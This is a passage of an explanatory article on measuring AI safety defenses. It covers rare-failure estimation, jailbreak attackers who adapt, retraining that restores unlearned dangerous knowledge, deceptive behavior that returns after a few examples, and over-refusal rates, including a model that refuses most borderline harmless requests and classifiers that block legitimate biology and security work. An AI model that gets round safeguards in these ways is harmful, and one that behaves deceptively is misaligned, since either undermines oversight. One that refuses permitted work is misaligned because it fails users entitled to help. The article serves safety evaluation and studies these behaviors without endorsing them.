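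Another model then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not designed as attacks, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The first figure is far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary replies, but the second is easy to check. A ranking based on one wording of each request could therefore change if the requests were reworded.

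Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to predict the worst results on unseen prompts, and their predictions were accurate. Their task was easier than that of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict the other 70%, so the unseen set was only about twice as large, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both sets.

#### When the weights go wrong

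The skewed source has to cover every way in which the real model fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term *under-coverage* for cases where it doesn't. Suppose the model in the example has a second kind of failure, which occurs 9 times in 100,000 replies and brings the true failure rate to 1 in 10,000, but the skewed version produces it only once in 10,000. A test of 500 samples has a 95% chance of missing the second kind entirely, in which case the estimate is ten times too low. If one does appear, its weight is 0.9, and the estimate is about 18 times too high. In the first, more likely case, the tester would have no warning of the error, because 50 failures with similar weights look like a precise measurement.

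False alarms by the judge distort the estimate even more. A plain refusal is slightly rarer in the skewed version than in the real model, so its weight is about 1.1. If the judge labels one refusal as harmful, that error adds 1.1/500 to the estimate, which is about 220 times the original failure rate of 1 in 100,000. People should check the harmful verdicts with the largest weights first.

Comparing two defenses also requires a separate skewed version for each model, and the defense whose failures are harder to find will look safer than it is. Running several differently skewed versions on each model is a partial check, because if they disagree, at least one has missed something.

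This kind of importance sampling requires access to the model's internals. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building a skewed version, and shift sampling effort towards half-written replies that seem to be heading for a failure. They still need to read the model's internal activity to identify those replies.

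#### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the ability to send prompts and read replies. They break a rare event into a series of more common ones. One of their targets was replies of 20,000 tokens or more, which waste computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the calculation went as follows:

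1. Of 1,000 random prompts, the top tenth got replies of more than 878 tokens.
2. Among new prompts similar to those, and also above 878 tokens, the top tenth passed 1,719.
3. Among prompts above 1,719 tokens, the top tenth passed 8,118.
4. Among prompts above 8,118 tokens, about a third reached 20,000.

Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have produced about one such reply.

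The prompts were token strings generated by a fixed random procedure, and changing that procedure changed the estimates for some models by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as comparisons under the same conditions, not as forecasts of real use.

The method is harder to apply to harmful answers because it needs a scale with intermediate values. Reply length is such a scale, but if a defense produces 1,000 flat refusals, all of them score zero for harm and there is no top tenth to start from. *SCARCE* (2026) tries to learn a suitable scale from the internal activity of a safety classifier.

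### Attackers don't choose prompts at random

All these estimates describe prompts drawn from a particular source. Someone trying to get past a defense keeps looking until a prompt works and then reuses it, so a prompt that makes up a billionth of ordinary traffic can make up most of an attacker's. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may.

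*SCARCE* poses the problem for a whole population of users, of whom a fraction η (eta) are attackers. If η is also the attackers' share of the requests, the expected number of failures in N requests is

N × [(1 − η) × ordinary failure rate + η × failure rate under attack].

Suppose defense T fails once in a million ordinary requests and defense U once in 100,000. In ten million requests, T should fail about 10 times and U about 100. Now suppose a phrase that defeats T half the time, but has no effect on U, circulates online, and 1 request in 10,000 uses it. T fails on about 500 of those 1,000 requests, so it now fails about five times as often as U overall. A buyer who compared only the failure rates on ordinary requests would have chosen T, the worse defense, even if those rates had been measured precisely.

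Jones and colleagues note that an optimized search for the worst prompt can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss other failures by searching in the wrong place. Rare-event estimates are most useful for accidental failures and for misuse by people who make no special effort. Against determined attackers, a tester learns more by strengthening the attack until each defense fails.

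### Increasing the pressure: the case of removed knowledge

Plots of ASR against the number of attempts allowed already apply this principle to jailbreaks. It is especially useful for models that supposedly lack dangerous knowledge. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and train it to stop refusing, so refusals offer little protection. Some developers instead try to remove dangerous material from the training data (*filtering*) or suppress the knowledge after training (*unlearning*).

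The usual test of unlearning is WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 four-option questions about biology related to biological weapons. A model that knows none of the answers should score about 25% by guessing. Several unlearning methods bring models down to that level, where a score doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. According to *REBEL* (2026), models scored about 25% on 100 of the questions after unlearning when tested with standard questioning methods, but prompts found by an automated search could still draw out the knowledge.

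#### The guessing floor is often above 25%

If a model knows a share k of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% would suggest that it knows 20%. This estimate is wrong if the options give the answer away. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They also showed three other models the options without the questions, and all three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions.

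The researchers trained three versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, one on unfiltered data and two on data with biology text filtered out. The table gives the three models' scores.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

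On the full set, both filtered models seem to have kept a fair amount of knowledge. On the 868 harder questions, they score closer to 25%, and both models were near chance when the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options. These scores can't be used to rank the two filters, because the strong one does slightly better on the full set and slightly worse on the 868 questions, and both gaps are easily small enough to be due to chance.

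#### How much retraining brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on biology text to see how quickly the knowledge would return. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The researchers don't consider this much effort in absolute terms, since each run took about 17 hours on two processors. They suggest that good training material would be the main obstacle for an attacker, and note that making the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000.

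A test that stops too early can hide a failure. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed deceptive behavior from a model and then tried to teach the model that behavior again. After ten examples, the model showed the behavior 2.2% of the time in one run and 3.3% in another. After 25 examples, the rate was 88.3%.

Later studies have measured the return of knowledge by how well a model predicts text on the subject, which avoids the guessing floor. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) retrained models on medical text until they predicted it as well as an unfiltered model. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering was up to ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, and its advantage grew with model size. *DETER* (2026) counts the tokens of medical text needed to match an unfiltered model in the same way, and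 reports that suppressing the subject during the original training was more robust than either filtering alone or unlearning afterwards.

#### What retraining effort can hide

How much retraining it takes to restore removed knowledge depends on the skill of whoever does it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough training settings. With poor settings, the knowledge may never return, which makes a weak defense look strong. A fair comparison requires searching for the best settings separately for each defense and reporting the successful run that took the least retraining, as in the study of token-level filtering.

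A model may also be slow to retrain for reasons unrelated to the knowledge it contains. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reexamined two of the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The unfiltered model typically needed 125 training updates to reach 60% accuracy on its training examples, and the strongly filtered one needed 150. Changing only the scaling of the unfiltered model's parameters raised the number of updates it needed to 225, although it still contained the knowledge. The same kind of change lowered the filtered model's number to 125.

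The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for scaling. This may be too broad, because accuracy on the training examples measures how fast a model memorizes them, while O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge on separate questions after far more training. But the result is a good reason not to treat a difference of 25 or 100 updates as a difference in knowledge. Testers should rescale each model before retraining it, since an attacker could do the same.

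Retraining is also only one way to test a defense. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer well. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no defense, alone or combined with others, withstood retraining together with a helpful passage, so models that had performed differently under retraining alone all failed again.

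## Comparing what defenses cost in refused harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses every request is useless, yet it scores 100% on a test made up only of harmful requests. Adding harmless requests to the test reveals the problem, because the chatbot's over-refusal rate is also 100%. Harmless requests can also help distinguish between real defenses whose attack success rates (ASRs) are all near 0%.

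### Two filters that both block 99% of attacks

A typical filter gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. If a tester tries many thresholds and plots the share of attacks blocked against the share of harmless requests blocked, the result is a *trade-off curve*, or ROC curve. A better filter has a higher curve. Changing the threshold only moves a filter along its curve.

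Suppose filters E and F both block 99% of attacks, but E wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and F blocks 4%. If a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, each filter stops 99 attacks, but E blocks about 5,000 harmless requests and F about 40,000. Testing on more attacks would never distinguish the filters at these settings, but testing each on about 280 harmless requests would, by the sample-size formula used earlier.

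F may simply have a stricter threshold, so a fair comparison sets both filters to the same over-refusal rate. To see what happens then, assume that each filter's risk scores follow a bell curve for harmless requests and an equally wide bell curve, centered d standard deviations higher, for attacks. With the threshold t standard deviations above the harmless average, the filter blocks

1 − Φ(t) of harmless requests and Φ(d − t) of attacks,

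where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below z standard deviations from its center. The rates in the example imply that d is 4.90 for E and 4.08 for F.

| Harmless requests blocked | Attacks blocked by E | Attacks blocked by F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.5% | 83.8% |
| 0.5% | 99.0% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| 4% | 99.92% | 99.0% |

When E and F each refuse 0.5% of harmless requests, attacks succeed 1% of the time against E and 6.7% of the time against F. The tie at 99% came from the choice of thresholds.

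Trade-off curves can also cross. A filter that only matches known attack phrases might block 90% of attacks at almost any threshold while blocking hardly any harmless requests. It would block more attacks than F at an over-refusal rate of 0.1% but fewer at 0.5%. The tester therefore has to compare filters at an over-refusal rate the service could accept, which depends on the harm at stake. Raising E's rate from 0.5% to 4% would block about one more attack and 35,000 more harmless requests a day. That might be worthwhile to prevent help with biological weapons but not to prevent insults.

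Setting two filters to the same low over-refusal rate takes a lot of data. If a filter blocks 5 of 1,000 harmless requests, its true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. Over that range, F would block 88% to 97% of attacks. Harmless requests are usually easy to collect, so a tester can use 100,000 of them to set the thresholds and a separate sample to check the result.

### Models without a threshold

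A model trained to refuse has no threshold for testers to adjust, so an ordinary test gives one point instead of a curve. If one model is better on both harmful and harmless requests, the comparison is easy. OpenAI reports such a *Pareto improvement* for GPT-6 Astra, which was safer than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones. If each model is better on one kind of request, the stricter one may have the better defense or may just refuse more of everything.

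A simple calculation can sometimes show which of two models better balances ASR against over-refusal. Suppose a lenient model has an ASR of 4% and refuses 1% of harmless requests, while a strict one has an ASR of 3% and refuses 30%. If the lenient model also refused a random 29% of all requests, its over-refusal rate would rise to 30% and its ASR would fall to 2.8%. The strict model therefore does worse than the lenient model with random refusals added. If the strict model's ASR were 1%, the calculation would not show which model was better. It also applies only to single attempts, because an attacker can get around random refusals by asking again.

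Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can roughly adjust how cautious the model is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' estimated robustness on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 logits. For an item of average steepness, with a discrimination of 1, that would raise a 50% refusal rate to 84%. The experiment used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many more harmless requests the models would refuse.

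Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both rates, with and without the system prompt used on claude.ai, the company's consumer service. The tests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
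|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's rate of unsafe replies by a factor of 11, from 5.33% to 0.47%, and raised its rate of refusing harmless requests from 0% to 0.34%. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 were nearly tied on harmful requests, and Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless ones. The gap in harmless requests refused is about 4.9 standard errors if the published margins are 95% intervals and 2.5 if they are single standard errors. Without the system prompt, both models refused almost no harmless requests, and Fable 5 did better on harmful ones.

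Which of the two models is better therefore depends on their instructions. A company building its own product should compare them under the system prompt it plans to use, and preferably under a stricter and a looser version. Astra's training lets OpenAI make the model's refusals stricter for users flagged as high risk. Testing Astra with and without this stricter setting would give two points on its trade-off curve.

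### Averages that reward refusing everything

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, across 134 models, those better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. Estimated ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

These correlations are strong, but they leave about 41 to 55% of the variation in one ability unexplained by the other. Some models do well on both. The correlations also describe differences between models, so they don't prove that improving one ability must damage the other.

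Averaging the three scores is misleading. A system that refuses everything gets 100% on the two harmful sets and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. A system that refuses 60% of the requests in each harmful set and answers 75% of the harmless ones averages 65%, so it ranks below the system that answers nothing. In the full collection of eight benchmarks, five give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is devoted to over-refusal.

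Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, so that all three scores rise with refusals. A 25-item adaptive test then reproduced the models' ranking on the average with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. The reversed average is easier to estimate because it measures only strictness. It is no better as a measure of safety, since a system that refuses everything would now score 100%.

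The researchers recommend reporting each ability separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. For someone comparing defenses, the two rates side by side are more useful than any average, because each service can weigh them differently.

### Falcon-H1R-7B: most refusals of both kinds

As an example, the table gives full-bank scores on two of the four scales for the five new models that Wang and colleagues tested. Higher scores are better on both scales, and zero is the average of the nine reference models.

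| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 3.60 | −2.20 |
| phi-4 | 2.19 | −0.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | −1.18 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| granite-4.1-8b | 0.30 | −0.54 |

Of the five models, Falcon is the best at resisting harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones. On a harmful item that an average reference model resists half the time, the Rasch formula predicts that Falcon resists 97% of the time. On a harmless item that the average reference model answers half the time, Falcon should answer only about 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues chose items near the borderline, so Falcon would refuse a far smaller share of everyday requests.

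A shortage of suitable items does not explain Falcon's low score. Falcon's estimate on the full bank barely changed, from −2.20 to −2.22, after the researchers generated new harmless items for it.

Phi-4 beats Phi-4-reasoning-plus on both scales, and Phi-4 and Olmo each beat Granite on both, so a buyer concerned only with these two behaviors can rule out Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Granite. The choice among Falcon, Phi-4 and Olmo depends on how much the buyer values each behavior. Adding Falcon's two scores to get 1.40 would not help, because one unit on the first scale is not equivalent to one unit on the second.

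To find out whether Falcon has a better defense than phi-4 or is just stricter, a tester could try system prompts that make Falcon more willing to answer until it refuses harmless requests as often as phi-4 does, and then compare the two on harmful requests.

### Over-refusal tests reach their limits too

Among the four Claude models in the table above, over-refusal without a system prompt ranged from 0% to 0.59%. Sonnet 5 clearly refused harmless requests more often than the others, but the rates for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 are too close to zero to rank them. Anthropic gives no margin of error for Fable 5.1's 0%. The margins on harmful requests suggest that Anthropic collected only about a fifteenth as many replies from Fable 5.1 as from Opus 5. If the same was true of harmless requests, Fable 5.1's real rate could be 0.05% or more, compared with Fable 5's reported 0.01%.

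Small public test sets have even less room to show differences between low refusal rates. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A model with a true over-refusal rate of 0.5% on such prompts would have a 29% chance of refusing none of them. Telling apart rates of 0.34% and 0.59%, like those of the two Fable models on claude.ai, would take about 11,600 prompts per model.

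OR-Bench-Hard has more and harder items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 1,318 on which their models gave different results, so it still separates models over a wide range of quality, though not necessarily the best ones. As with attacks, a set near its limit needs harder items, and people have to check that the new requests are harmless.

Some developers leave over-refusal out of their main safety tables. In April 2026, OpenAI published GPT-5.5's safe-reply rates on the Production Benchmarks without an over-refusal rate beside them. The Astra card, published in September, includes a chart of both rates.

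#### Measuring the whole system

An over-refusal rate near zero may cover only part of a product. Anthropic measured the rates in its table without the classifiers and other safeguards it adds in production. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about outside tests of that model, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic may have meant to block some of those questions, but a biologist could learn little from a rate of 0.01% about what using Fable 5 was like.

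The same article describes two ways of counting blocked requests. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of its tasks, and it included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included the substitute answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first is closer to what a customer receives, while the second shows more clearly how much the filter lowers Fable 5's performance.

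Anthropic's tests of its cybersecurity classifiers show why tests need both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test of harmful requests. But on real traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 and more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some harmful requests in a related test about finding weaknesses in compiled programs, so its lower rate does not make it the best of the four. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless work.

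Developers can also refuse fewer harmless requests by finding out who is asking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. Evaluators should therefore report over-refusal rates separately for the public and for approved users.

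### When a partial answer is best

Refusal rates work best when a request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless, but many requests are neither. Suppose someone asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. A good reply names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after breathing the fumes, without giving quantities. Another model might only say to be careful with cleaning products, which doesn't help the user. Both models get perfect scores for safety and over-refusal, because neither one refuses the request or helps a poisoner.

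A model's score on harmful requests also depends on the grading policy. Anthropic says that most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on these requests came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but gave details about injecting more safely. The judge counted many such replies as harmful because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. Anthropic describes this grading as deliberately conservative. Under a different policy on harm reduction, some of these replies would count as good answers, and Fable 5.1's score would rise without any change in the model.

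A low ASR is hard to interpret when the questions have both protective and harmful uses. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on 2 of 100 such *dual-use* questions and on none of 100 harmful ones. These results are nearly perfect for robustness, but the test did not measure whether a security team asking the same dual-use questions would also have gone without answers.

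The user's purpose may also become clear only over several messages. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. A model that refuses at the first mention of a dangerous subject would avoid giving harmful help, but it might also refuse someone who needed support.

For requests like these, a tester can have experts list what a good reply should include and what it must leave out, then score each list separately. In the example about cleaners, the good reply would get full marks on both lists, the vague one would get full marks only on the second, and a reply with exact quantities would lose marks on the second. These scores still depend on the experts' policy as well as on the judge.
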